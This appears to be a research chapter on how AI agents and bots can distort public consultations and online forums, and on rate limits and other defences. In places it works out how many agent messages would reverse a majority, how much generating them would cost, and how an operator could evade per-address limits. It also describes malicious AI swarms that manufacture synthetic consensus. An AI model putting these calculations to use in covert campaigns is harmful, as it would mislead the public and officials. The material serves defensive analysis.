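Small shifts could still add up across a network, and researchers have used simulations to find out how. The best-known is by Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*. The "agents" in such a model are simple simulated people and not AI agents. Cabrera and colleagues reuse its rules and set them out in detail. Each simulated person has a fixed opinion, for or against. Each also has a fixed willingness to self-censor between 0 and 1, and a level of confidence that changes. At each step, person $i$ looks at the neighbours who are speaking and compares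 the number who agree, $n_s$, with the number who disagree, $n_o$:

$$\delta_i = \frac{n_s - n_o}{n_s + n_o}$$

The model adds $\delta_i$ to a running total $\hat{c}_i$, which cannot fall below zero, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$c_i = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\hat{c}_i}} - 1$$

The person speaks if their confidence is above their willingness to self-censor, and otherwise stays silent.

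Suppose a woman in this network has a running total of 0.5 and a willingness to self-censor of 0.2. Two of her neighbours are speaking on her side and two against, so $\delta_i$ is 0. Her confidence is 0.24, which is above 0.2, so she speaks. If a bot then joins the other side, she sees two for and three against, and $\delta_i$ is −0.2. Her total drops to 0.3 and her confidence to 0.15, so she stops speaking. The neighbours on her side no longer count her as support, which may silence one of them too.

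In a model by Ross and colleagues, bots making up 2–4% of the network, or 20 to 40 accounts in a network of 1,000, could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though people often quote it as a threshold for real platforms.

The most important condition is that the population is highly polarised. If the two sides are equal, each should, by symmetry, come out on top about half the time without bots. Read this way, the bots raise their side's chances from about one half to two thirds. They can decide a close contest, but the result doesn't suggest that a 2–4% share of bots could overturn a large majority. When Cabrera and colleagues varied the split in their own version of the model, which had no bots, the smaller side almost entirely disappeared from view once it fell below about 30%.

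The spread of pressure also depends on the structure of the network. The 2019 model has no separate communities, so pressure spreads everywhere. Cabrera and colleagues found that a network divided into more and smaller communities, with fewer links between them, leaves more places where a minority keeps talking. The effect of the bots also depended on their position in the network and how densely connected it was. Another simulation, *The strength of weak bots*, suggests that bots with few direct contacts may spread their views more effectively than well-connected ones, because the people they reach keep influencing people the bots don't reach. This does not contradict the earlier finding, since the simulation models changes of opinion, not silence. But an organiser could not use the two studies to predict which accounts are most dangerous.

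Finally, the 2–4% is a share of accounts, so it cannot be compared with the message shares in the previous section. Under the rules above, a speaking neighbour counts once however often they post, so a limit on messages per account would make no difference in this model. The model also assumes that people cannot tell which of their neighbours are bots, and that they learn about public opinion only from their neighbours, never from a poll.

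### Are officials swayed?

Many officials know from experience that a full inbox may reflect one organised group. Weaver thinks her results apply to them anyway, but this is an inference, because her experiments had students read three comments and none tested officials at work. *The Sound of One Trap Flapping*, by Conner, reports her warning that hearing repeatedly from one person or a vocal minority may lead decision makers to overestimate how many people agree. She advises them to remember that a familiar message is not necessarily a popular one, and to ask people who represent the wider group.

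In the best-known field experiment with AI-written letters, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators in 2020, as if from constituents. Students had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early large language model, had written the rest. Legislators replied to the machine-written emails less often, but the difference was less than two percentage points. This showed that a model could already pass for a constituent by email. The experiment did not test the effect of volume, since each legislator received only a few emails, and a reply does not show that a legislator changed position.

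Better evidence on volume comes from US rulemaking, and it suggests that agencies discount large numbers of comments. Steven Balla and colleagues found that the US Environmental Protection Agency was less responsive to mass comment campaigns than to other comments. This is consistent with British practice, where officials customarily discount the split for and against, and with the UK health department setting aside the flagged vaping responses.

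But in most of these cases the messages looked alike, so officials could see what they were discounting. When agents write each letter afresh, the letters seem to come from many people who reached the same view separately. Evidence from Connor Desai and colleagues suggests that this kind of agreement keeps gaining weight as it grows. Agencies' record of resisting identical letters is therefore only weak evidence that they will resist varied ones.

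Officials can also give little weight to the number of comments in their own analysis and still publish it. When the FTC published its count of noncompete comments, people outside the agency had only the totals to go on, so unlike those who had read the comments, they could not tell how many sounded alike.

### The argument about synthetic consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about several of these mechanisms working together. They describe a "malicious AI swarm" as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

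Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm can plant the same idea in many separate communities, in each community's own style, and like the posts to make them look popular. Members see what appear to be independent people agreeing, including people from groups that normally disagree. They then change their opinions, because people rely more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Some pass the idea on, which adds real voices to the false ones. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus. They add that it damages collective judgment, since the average of many guesses beats an expert's only if the guesses are independent.

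The psychological part of this argument has the most support. The experiments above show that apparent agreement makes people believe a claim more and think it is more popular, and that people often fail to check whether sources are independent. There is also good evidence that language models can persuade people in laboratory settings.

Schroeder and colleagues forecast that one operator could run thousands of personas, that swarms could run millions of small tests to find the most effective wording, and that a constant presence could gradually change a community's language and identity. They describe the ways these abilities could lead to political harm as "conditional claims" that depend on whether platforms reward coordinated messages from unknown sources. They also say that trends such as growing scepticism about unverified content and moves to smaller communities might limit the damage.

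Schroeder and colleagues cite the main contrary evidence themselves. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large covert campaign on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff limited how fast and how cheaply the campaign could adapt, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. That is plausible, but no one has shown that adaptation would have widened the campaign's reach. The evidence is also less reassuring for a small forum or a consultation. Reach is hard to get on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but everyone who reads a thread of 200 comments sees the agents' comments, and officials may have to read every response to a consultation.

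A few experiments have tested parts of the argument with AI agents. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people who discussed a question with several agents changed their opinions more, and felt more pressure to go along with the majority, than people who talked to one. When the agents agreed with them, their views became more extreme. So a group of agents can exert something like peer pressure, at least in a short conversation.

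In the 2026 experiment on shared conventions, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, people resisted expressions they took to be AI-generated, and this resistance affected which conventions won. If the same holds for political opinions, a swarm would lose some of its influence whenever readers suspected it. The covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView used undisclosed agents in a real forum, but to persuade individuals rather than to make an opinion look popular. The claim that many undisclosed agents can make a real community misjudge its own opinion over months is still a forecast.

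Suspicion also does harm. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may be happy to be caught, because exposure makes people doubt everyone else, and that opponents can discredit a real person by calling them a bot. They also expect ranking algorithms and readers to fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame when they no longer trust ordinary posts. In a consultation, officials might similarly give more weight to organisations they already know. That would make a swarm less effective, but it would also disadvantage residents writing in for the first time.

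## Estimating how far agents can shift the balance of opinion

Many consultations end in a published percentage, such as the share of respondents who support a proposal. An organiser can use simple arithmetic to work out how many agent messages it would take to move that percentage by a given amount. They can do this before a consultation opens, or afterwards to test how far to trust the result.

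### How many messages reverse a majority

Suppose people send $N$ messages, of which a share $p$ support a proposal, and agents send $M$ messages, of which a share $q$ support it. Anyone who counts all the messages together will see support of

$$s = \frac{pN + qM}{N + M}$$

If 1,000 people write in, 60% of them in favour, and agents add 300 messages against, observed support is 600 / 1,300, or 46%.

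To find the point at which a majority disappears, suppose that every agent opposes the proposal, so $q = 0$. Observed support is below half when $pN$ is less than half of $N + M$, which rearranges to

$$M > N(2p - 1)$$

The right-hand side is the supporters' lead over the opponents. In the example, 600 people are for and 400 against, so 200 opposing messages produce a tie and one more reverses the result.

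An operator who wants the messages to look natural can have a share $q$ of the agents support the proposal. The threshold is then $N(2p-1)/(1-2q)$, as long as $q < 1/2$.

| Support among people | Agent messages needed per 1,000 human ones, if all oppose | The same, if a tenth support | Agents' message share, if all oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 125 | 9% |
| 60% | 200 | 250 | 17% |
| 70% | 400 | 500 | 29% |
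| 80% | 600 | 750 | 38% |
| 90% | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |

If all the agents oppose the majority view, they never need to write much more than half of the messages to reverse the apparent balance of opinion, even when people are unanimous. Having a tenth of the agents take the other side requires only a quarter more agent messages, so the operator can easily avoid a suspiciously one-sided flood.

If agents write a share $m$ of the messages, and support is $p$ among people and $q$ among agents, then observed support differs from $p$ by $m(q - p)$. A group that writes a tenth of the messages can therefore move the result by at most ten percentage points. The 46 people who sent about a tenth of the comments on Japan's energy plan could have reversed only a majority smaller than about 55%.

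An organiser rarely knows exactly which messages came from agents, but may be willing to guess an upper limit, $m$, for their share. If observed support is $s$, support among people must then lie between $(s - m)/(1 - m)$, if all the agents were in favour, and $s/(1 - m)$, if all were against. With observed support of 45% and up to 10% agents, the range is 39% to 50%. With up to 30% agents it is 21% to 64%, which is too wide to tell which side had the majority.

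### The 2023 vaping consultation

The formula can be applied to the UK's consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The health department removed 90,835 responses it had flagged as automated and analysed the other 27,921. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 79.6% of those who answered the question wanted restrictions on disposable vapes, 18% did not and 2.4% did not know. Maani and Gilmore calculate that 81.3% would have appeared opposed if the department had included the flagged responses.

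By the formula, 27,921 × (2 × 0.796 − 1), or about 16,530, automated opposing responses would have erased the majority for restrictions. Whoever was responsible sent five and a half times as many. Even if two in five of the automated responses had supported the restrictions, the result would still have been reversed. The department needed to catch at least 82% of the automated responses for the majority to show in the results.

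The two published percentages may not have the same denominator. The 79.6% is a share of the people who answered that question, and respondents could skip any question. If all 27,921 had answered it, adding the flagged responses to the 18% who disagreed would give 80.7% opposed, not 81.3%. Maani and Gilmore may have subtracted the supporters' share of all responses, 18.7%, from 100%, which would count "don't know" as opposition. The figures would also fit if about 1,100 people had skipped the question. In that case 16,530 would fall to about 15,900, so it is best read as an upper limit, but the conclusion is the same either way.

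The "don't know" answers also mean that supporters can lose their majority before opponents outnumber them. The next table gives the number of opposing responses needed for opponents to outnumber supporters on four of the consultation's questions, assuming everyone answered.

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed | Opposing responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict disposable vapes | 79.6% | 18% | 17,200 |
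| Ban disposable vapes outright | 69% | 26.2% | 11,950 |
| Never sell tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards | 63.2% | 32.2% | 8,660 |
| Exempt specialist vape shops from display rules | 48.5% | 46.1% | 670 |

The automated responses targeted one of the hardest majorities to overturn in the consultation. On the last question, one person filling in the form by hand, taking a minute each time, could have changed which side was ahead in about 11 hours.

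#### How the department spotted the responses

The UK government describes the 90,835 responses as "unambiguously" automated. Their data did not fit the route a person takes through the online form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. The form, from the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), paired its multiple-choice questions with text boxes of up to 300 words, and the flagged responses left all the text boxes blank.

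An agent could fill in the form page by page in an ordinary browser, as a person does. At late-2026 prices, GPT-6.2 Sol would write 16,530 different 250-word comments for those boxes for about $230. The department's software grouped similar comments from individuals, and officials then worked out the main arguments from the groups and a sample of quotations. Thousands of invented comments could therefore have added to the list of main arguments, as well as affecting the percentages.

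A department spokesperson said the controls "worked effectively in this case", which seems fair. But Maani told the same newspaper, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". Some of the remaining 27,921 responses may have been automated too.

#### What the department would not release

Maani and Gilmore made a Freedom of Information Act request for all the responses, and the department refused because of the cost. They then asked only for those flagged as automated. The department refused again, citing national security and law enforcement exemptions that it said covered the metadata and demographic data. When they asked for only the answers, it released a summary table and a data file. The department has not disclosed its specific detection methods.

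Publishing the methods in full would help the next operator evade them, but the refusals leave outsiders relying on the department's word. The formula allows a partial check. The majority for restrictions holds unless more than about 16,530 of the flagged responses, or 18%, came from real opponents, and it seems very unlikely that so many real people sent duplicate answers from a few addresses.

#### Who sent them

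Nobody knows how far agents can shift the balance of opinion. According to Bot Mutiny, Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity of the submissions suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to the tobacco industry's record of organising mass submissions. In an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

The industry was active in this debate. In *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, Matthes, Legg and colleagues (2025) studied 43 submissions from tobacco and nicotine businesses and groups linked to them, made to the consultation and to a later parliamentary inquiry. Multinational tobacco companies and groups with current links to them sent 42% of these submissions, and they opposed the generational tobacco ban and the limits on vape flavours, packaging and displays.

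However, the automated responses ignored all of those proposals and concentrated on disposable vapes. The department also asked respondents to declare links to the tobacco industry, and of those who declared one and answered the question, 64% wanted disposable vapes restricted. Tobacco companies could still be responsible, since whoever ran a covert campaign would be unlikely to declare it. But the pattern fits someone with an interest in disposable vapes at least as well as it fits a tobacco company, and the department did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

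#### "AI bots"

Several news reports attributed the responses to artificial intelligence, including Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and the headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* (2026). The study does not identify the technology that produced them, and the University of Bath, where Gilmore works, refers only to bots and automated responses. Because the responses consisted of a few ticked boxes, they don't show what AI agents can do to a consultation, but they are good evidence that somebody was willing to try to influence one with automated responses before agents made it easier.

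### Where AI has already increased demand

The broadest source on surges in which AI did play a part is the dataset Schmitz, Hammond and Chan published in August 2026. They study workload, which a count of opinions leaves out. By their definition, agentic flooding occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service and the surge substantially strains the service. Their "agents" include ordinary chatbots that can search the web, so a request counts even if a person pasted the chatbot's text into the form.

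They covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and courts to public participation. For each combination, a language model with web search listed services that AI might be flooding, and this produced 2,288 candidates. To enter the dataset, a candidate had to meet three criteria:

- There was a specific, plausible way in which AI could make the service easier to use.
- Official statements or another good source showed that demand had changed accordingly. A rise in the volume figures was not enough.
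- A government body or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Language models gathered and reviewed the evidence, and a person checked each case before accepting it. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

Fifty cases involved more requests, 76 involved longer or more complex ones, and 42 involved both. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The cases from public participation include comments on German environmental assessments, consultations on local plans in the UK, and Japan's energy plan.

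In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text, rather than an agent that worked through government websites by itself. Most users seem to have acted in good faith, though a few cases were organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

The 84 cases found among 2,288 candidates (3.7%) don't show how common these surges are, because the candidates were not a random sample of services and the requirement that somebody publicly blame AI probably excluded many real cases. It may also have let in some false ones, because officials can be wrong about why demand rose. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and a few of those surges began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. For these reasons, Schmitz and colleagues make no causal or statistical claims from the data. The dataset does show that officials in many countries believe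 AI is increasing demand on their services.

Submissions can also do damage in two separate ways, by distorting observed support and by adding to the reading load. A letter that grows from one page to forty takes far longer to read but still counts as one message, so observed support does not change. The vaping responses would have reversed the result, yet they contained nothing to read.

### A few operators, or an agent for everyone

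How much of each kind of damage to expect depends on who ends up with the agents. Imagine a city of 100,000 adults, 60% of whom support a new tram line. Only 1% respond to the consultation, which is typical for local decisions, and opponents are keener to respond, so 700 opponents and 300 supporters write in. Before anyone uses an agent, $p$ in the formula is therefore 0.3, which is the level of support among people who chose to write. They can differ greatly from the public.

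Here are two ways agents could change this. In the first, a single operator adds 5,000 messages against the tram. In the second, most people have an agent that drafts and files a comment on request, and 30% of supporters and 40% of opponents use it. Officials need five minutes to read and record each message.

| | People only | One operator with 5,000 messages | An agent for most people |
|---|---|---|---|
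| Messages | 1,000 | 6,000 | 34,000 |
| People behind them | 1,000 | 1,001 | 34,000 |
| Observed support (true figure 60%) | 30% | 5% | 53% |
| Hours of reading | 83 | 500 | 2,833 |

The operator makes the result much less accurate. If a rival operator added 5,000 messages for the tram, observed support would be 48%. This would mostly reflect the two operators sending the same number of messages, though it would look like a closely divided public. As agent messages increase, observed support moves towards $q$, whatever people think.

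The result is closest to the truth when most people have an agent, but this depends on the response rates I chose, and more participation does not always improve the balance. The observed ratio of supporters to opponents is the true ratio divided by how many times as likely opponents are to respond. Before agents, opponents were 3.5 times as likely to write, so the true ratio of 1.5 became 0.43, or 30% support. Agents reduced the factor to 1.33. If they had instead multiplied both response rates by 20, officials would have received 20,000 messages and apparent support would still have been 30%, but the number of messages would have made that wrong figure look much more convincing.

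The gap may narrow. The effort of writing probably deters people who mildly approve more than people who are angry, so removing it should bring in more of the mild supporters. But the tools sold so far, such as the £45 planning service, are mostly for objectors.

People with one agent each could also send different numbers of messages. Suppose that a tenth of the 34,000 people have their agents send ten comments each and everyone else sends one. That tenth would write 53% of the total, about the same share as the most active tenth on Naver. Participation was even more unequal on Moltbook, where every writer was an agent. Giving everyone an agent reduces inequality only if people use their agents to a similar extent.

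If both things happen at once, wide participation protects less against operators than one might hope. At a given level of support, the threshold grows in proportion to the number of people who write. With ten times as many genuine responses and the same 79.6% support, reversing the vaping result would have taken about 165,000 messages, and generating the text on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost around $2,300. Where the public is closely split, the threshold can fall even as participation rises. In the tram example with 34,000 responses, supporters lead by only 2,000.

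### When sensible use overloads a shared channel

In the example where most people have an agent, officials would need 2,833 hours to read the comments, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person. If the team has only 500 hours, it can spend 53 seconds on each comment. Each resident sent one comment on a matter that affects them, as the city asked, so nobody has abused the system.

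The problem is that reading a comment takes up the officials' time, not the sender's. Another comment takes perhaps two minutes to write and five for an official to read. If the officials' time is fixed, those five minutes are taken from everyone else's comments, and each of the other commenters loses too little to notice. A resident who held back to spare the officials would lose their own say and barely shorten the queue. Economists know this pattern from fishing grounds and common pasture, which can be ruined by many people each making reasonable use of them.

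Schmitz and colleagues compare it with people filing many hopeless lawsuits, each of which they are entitled to file, until the court cannot cope. Such people used to be rare enough for courts to handle one by one. Many services also run close to capacity, and some governments tolerate, or even maintain, complicated procedures because the complexity keeps demand down.

Overload starts when reading all the messages would take more hours than the team has. With 500 hours and five minutes per message, the limit is 6,000 messages, or one each from 6% of the city's adults. If agents make the messages longer, so that each takes 15 minutes to read, the limit falls to 2,000, or 2% of adults. Most of the cases in the dataset involved longer or more complex requests, so a team that plans only for more messages will underestimate the load.

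The same happens on a forum, except that the members do the reading. If 200 members each have an agent that posts five times a day, the forum gets 1,000 posts a day, which take more than four hours to read at 15 seconds each. Five posts a day is not excessive for any one member, but most members will stop reading long before the end, so a post's chance of being seen will depend on timing or on the ranking algorithm.

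So far the strain on governments has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues consider it modest compared with earlier mass comment campaigns, and they think services are unlikely to collapse, because governments can always make it harder to apply. They worry more about whom that would deter. But these cases mostly date from before agents could reliably fill in forms, so they are a limited guide to how fast demand could grow.

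### When some people have better agents

The calculations above assume that agents are equally available to both sides. Suppose instead that the 20,000 richest residents of the city have capable paid agents and the other 80,000 have free ones or none. The tram is supported by 30% of the rich group and 67.5% of the rest, which still makes 60% overall. If half of the rich group and a tenth of the rest respond, officials get 18,000 comments, of which 8,400, or 47%, are in favour, even though most residents support the tram. Checks for bots or duplicates would find nothing wrong, because every comment came from a different, real resident.

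Income matters here only because it is correlated with opinion. If both groups had the same views, unequal response rates would not change the balance of opinion. An organiser who knows roughly who responded can check for unequal rates. In the vaping consultation, for example, people aged 75 or over were 2.4% of the individuals who replied but 8.7% of the population. Income is harder to check because consultations seldom ask about it.

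Better agents can also give each comment more weight. A capable agent may find a legal argument that officials have to answer, while a free one writes a paragraph that they can file under "general opposition". Two people who hold the same opinion and submit one comment each then have different effects on the decision, and counting comments will not reveal the difference.

Sometimes an interested party supplies the agent, and access to it then depends directly on a person's opinion. In 2026 the European Commission consulted on stricter tobacco rules. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that the Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS attributed about 30% of the responses to AI. Nearly all of those came from one tool made by Philip Morris, according to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, an account by the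 anti-tobacco campaign group Génération Sans Tabac. The company promoted the tool through posters in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers, with its own name only in small print. DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool helped opponents of the rules build their arguments but offered supporters nothing. Philip Morris denied steering the responses and called the campaign a legitimate contribution.

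If 30% of the responses came from the tool and all of them opposed the rules, a majority of up to 71% in favour among the other respondents would look like a minority overall. It is less clear that officials should subtract these responses than the vaping ones, which had no known people behind them. These apparently came from customers who chose to take part, and many probably meant what they sent. Philip Morris distorted the result by recruiting one side and writing its letters. Removing the letters would silence real smokers, but counting them at face value would give the company a large say in what the public appears to think.

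## Limiting how fast anyone can post

A rate limit caps how often one account or address may post. It would have stopped a flood like the one that reached the UK vaping consultation from a few network addresses, but it does much less against an operator who spreads the same messages over many accounts.

### How a rate limit works

A common way to set a limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are permits to post and have nothing to do with the units of text that AI providers charge for. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes the rule in four steps, which on a forum would work like this:

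1. Each account has a bucket, which starts full. The most tokens it can hold is its capacity.
2. Each message costs one token. If the bucket has a token, the forum accepts the message and removes the token.
3. If the bucket is empty, the forum rejects the message.
4. The forum adds new tokens at a constant rate, whether or not the member is posting, until the bucket is full again.

Suppose the bucket holds 5 tokens and the forum adds one every ten minutes. A member who finds a busy thread in the evening can post five replies in a row, but then has to wait for the next token. The bucket is full again after 50 minutes without posting. With capacity $B$ and refill rate $r$, one account can send at most $B + rT$ messages in a period $T$, which here is 5 + 144 = 149 in a day. The daily volume depends mainly on the refill rate, so a forum can raise the capacity enough to make normal conversation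 feel possible without adding many messages.

The organiser also has to choose whose bucket a message draws on. Forums usually give each account its own, so the limit is only as strong as the controls on opening accounts. Many consultations have no accounts, so they have to use the network address or the device. Everyone in a household, office or library may share one address, so a strict limit per address will turn away real people, while an operator can rent more addresses. A site can recognise a device by a cookie or its browser settings, but an agent can start each submission in a fresh browser.

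If a consultation is open for eight weeks and allows one response per address per day, an operator with 296 addresses could send 16,530 responses, enough to have erased the majority in the vaping consultation. If it allowed only one response per address for the whole eight weeks, the operator would need 16,530 addresses, but two adults in the same flat could not both reply.

### What the limit bounds

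An operator with $A$ accounts can send at most

$$V = A\,(B + rT)$$

messages. Over more than a few hours the capacity hardly matters, so the total is roughly accounts times rate times time. One post every ten minutes still allows 144 a day from one account and 7,200 a day from 50 accounts. If the forum doubles the wait, the operator can open another 50 accounts.

Most agents would never reach such a limit. The average agent on Moltbook wrote about one message a day, and only the busiest, at about 300 a day, would have had to slow down.

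A daily posting limit would also restrict people who post a lot. *Trollthrottle* (2020), a design for capping comments to make astroturfing more expensive, considers a limit of 20 messages a day. In June 2019 this would have affected 206,855 of 6,619,612 Reddit users, or about 3%. One user averaged 96 messages a day on a cricket forum. *Trollthrottle* also cites an attempt to contact suspected bots, many of which turned out to be real people posting well over 150 politically divisive messages a day.

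Adding limits of 100 messages a week and 300 a month to the daily limit of 20 would have affected only 443 more Reddit users, presumably because nearly everyone who writes that much also passes 20 on some day. The monthly limit is worth adding because it halves the number of messages an operator can send from each account, from 600 in 30 days to 300, and affects almost no one else.

A posting limit can backfire. If the owner of the 100-member example forum caps everyone at ten messages, an operator with 1,000 accounts that post once each is unaffected. Any members who would have posted more than ten messages have to post less, which raises the operator's share of the discussion.

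| | No cap | Cap of ten messages per account |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the 100 members | 280 | 190 |
| Share of members' messages from the most active member | 36% | 5% |
| Gini index among members | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Messages from the operator | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Operator's share of all messages | 78% | 84% |

The cap makes participation among the members much more equal, as intended. But it removes only messages from people, so the operator's share of the messages goes up.

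Rate limits work against an operator who uses few accounts. Almost any cap would have stopped the four accounts that wrote about a third of all comments on Moltbook. A limit also slows a flood of posts, which gives moderators hours instead of minutes to notice it.

### Naver's limits after the Druking case

Naver's posting limits are the best documented of any large comment section, and it introduced them because of a manipulation scandal. A blogger known as Druking posted 20,000 comments in January 2018 alone and used macros, programs that click automatically, to cast 2.1 million likes and dislikes, according to *Korean Portals Drag Heels Over Online Opinion-Rigging*, a news report reposted by HanCinema. Taipei Times (2020) reports that a court found a provincial governor guilty of colluding with a blogger in the wider scheme, which generated more than 88 million likes and dislikes before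 the 2017 presidential election.

Druking cast about a hundred votes for every comment because votes decided which comments people saw. As *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) explains, Naver let readers sort comments by votes, the top few got far more exposure than the rest, and readers took them as a sign of what most people thought.

Kang, in *Naver Strengthens Comment Policy Ahead of Presidential Election*, lists the rules that Naver introduced in April 2018:

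- at most three comments per person on each article
- at least 60 seconds between comments
- at most 50 likes or dislikes a day
- at least ten seconds between votes

People found ways around Naver's limit of three comments per article, and Naver closed them one at a time. People could delete a comment and post another, so in 2021 Naver began counting deleted comments towards the limit. In 2024 it limited each person to ten replies per article, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver "Immediate Deletion of Election Law Violation Comments"*. By 2025 it also limited each person to 20 comments and 40 replies in 24 hours, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver News Political Comments Drop by Over 60%* (2025). The newspaper describes this as a limit per article, but that would contradict the three-comment rule, so it is probably a daily total.

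People can get around all of these rules by using more accounts. In 2018, renting an account for a day cost about 900 won (83 cents), according to HanCinema. That price makes it possible to estimate how much the limits would have added to the cost of Druking's campaign.

| Activity | Daily limit per account | Account-days needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 comments | 20 | 1,000 | $830 |
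| 2.1 million votes | 50 | 42,000 | $35,000 |
| 88 million votes | 50 | 1.76 million | $1.5 million |

These figures are rough, since they combine a 2018 price with a daily comment limit reported in 2025, and renting accounts on this scale would probably push the price up. Still, the limit on votes looks like a serious obstacle, unlike the limit on comments. Articles in Kim and Noh's data averaged 324 comments. If each account can post three comments on an article, an operator could match that number with 108 accounts, for about $90, and use the same accounts on other articles that day.

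#### Did the limits change anything?

There is little evidence on the effects of such limits. The closest study concerns another change Naver made after the scandal, when it began listing the newest comments first instead of those with the most reactions. In *Does rule change cause activity change?*, Baek, Jang and Kim (2020) estimated the effect by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. The number of comments did not change, but the number of votes fell significantly and voting became less one-sided. Some of that fall could be due to the limit on votes, unless the comparison group was under the same limit. If the new order was responsible, it reduced the incentive to rig votes by making them matter less, without limiting how many anyone could cast.

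Kim and Noh did not test whether the limits affected concentration, though their monthly data cover the introduction of the limits. A large effect seems unlikely. Three comments per article is a low limit for someone who cares about one story, but someone who comments on many stories can still write far more than anyone else.

Naver users posted 8,698,234 comments on political articles during the 22-day campaign before the 2022 presidential election, and 3,315,747 in the 22 days before the 2025 election, a drop of 61.9%. The three-comment rule was in force during both campaigns, so it cannot explain the drop. Naver credits its automatic filter, a label on the profiles of restricted users, and a quiz those users must complete to have their restrictions lifted. The Asia Business Daily also points out that more people were online during the pandemic.

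Making comment histories public may have spread participation more evenly on Naver without limiting how much anyone could post. Naver made each user's history public in March 2020. Bu's *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* reports the company's figures for June compared with the start of that year: about 8% more people commented, each wrote about 8% less, and the total hardly changed. The cause is uncertain because these are Naver's own before-and-after figures, from the first months of the pandemic. An operator with many accounts would also have less to fear from a public history than a person with one account.

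Naver has since gone well beyond posting limits. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Introduce "Malicious Comment Index"* describes a plan to hide comments on political articles by default and close the comment list automatically when votes surge. In March 2026, Naver removed the comments below political articles until the June election, according to Design Compass' *Naver suspends comments on political articles during election season* (2026). Readers could still open a separate list, sorted only by date, where accounts with a verified identity could post up to three comments per article.

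### Fees, CAPTCHAs and other obstacles

A rate limit is a form of friction, which is anything that makes it harder to submit. Governments added friction in response to 14 of the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. If an AI agent can deal with the friction for its user, the friction mostly deters people who do not have an agent.

Schmitz and colleagues cite 2024 research showing that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to check that a visitor is human, no longer do so reliably, and agents have become much better at using websites since then. A CAPTCHA might still stop a crude script, such as one that ticks the same three boxes thousands of times. But people with poor eyesight or little practice online find the puzzles hardest, and some will give up. Quizzes and long forms have the same problem.

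Fees are different because somebody has to pay them however the text was written. Officials in Australia pointed to a wave of AI-generated freedom-of-information requests for government documents, and the government considered bringing back a fee for such requests. A $2 charge for each response to the vaping consultation would have added about $33,000 to the cost of reversing the result, compared with about $230 for generating the text. That would deter a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company whose product the government proposed to ban. It would also deter many residents from responding, especially poorer ones and those without a bank card. Fees are not an option for some services, since many jurisdictions prohibit charging people to apply for welfare.

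Sometimes a government can put the burden on the organiser instead of the resident. In the Netherlands, companies had been filing objections to property valuations on owners' behalf. A narrow reform stopped such companies from collecting fees on certain types of request, but owners could still object.

An in-person step, such as a hearing or an appointment, is the hardest for an agent to get past because an agent cannot attend, so an operator would have to pay people to go. But in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the planner Kelly Hickler says online commenting during the pandemic brought in people who have caring responsibilities, mobility issues or disabilities, or who work shifts. These people would be the first to drop out again if they had to attend in person.

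Blocking network addresses, as Japanese authorities did in the consultation on the energy plan, burdens ordinary participants the least. It is quick to set up and suits cases like that one, in which a few people send many submissions from their own connections. An operator can switch addresses within seconds, though, and anyone who shares a blocked address loses access too. Blocking all automated visitors to a government website would be more thorough, but it would also shut out people who need an agent to complete the form.

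### Long submissions

A cap on the number of requests does not limit their length. It would not have helped in 34 of the 84 surges, which involved only longer or more complex requests.

An organiser might cap submissions at the number the team has time to read. If agents then make each comment three times as long, the team can read only a third of them, although nobody has broken the cap. A cap may encourage this, since anyone allowed only one message has a reason to put everything into it.

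A word limit, such as the 300-word text boxes on the UK vaping form, keeps submissions short, but it also cuts short detailed evidence from a hospital or research group, which is often what officials most need. Another approach is to limit the work that a submission causes. British freedom-of-information law lets an authority refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists this among officials' existing powers, along with the power to refuse vexatious or repeated requests, and notes that Parliament did not design any of them with machine-written requests in mind. Consultations are harder to protect this way, because officials have to read a comment before they know whether it was worth the time.

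### Will friction be enough?

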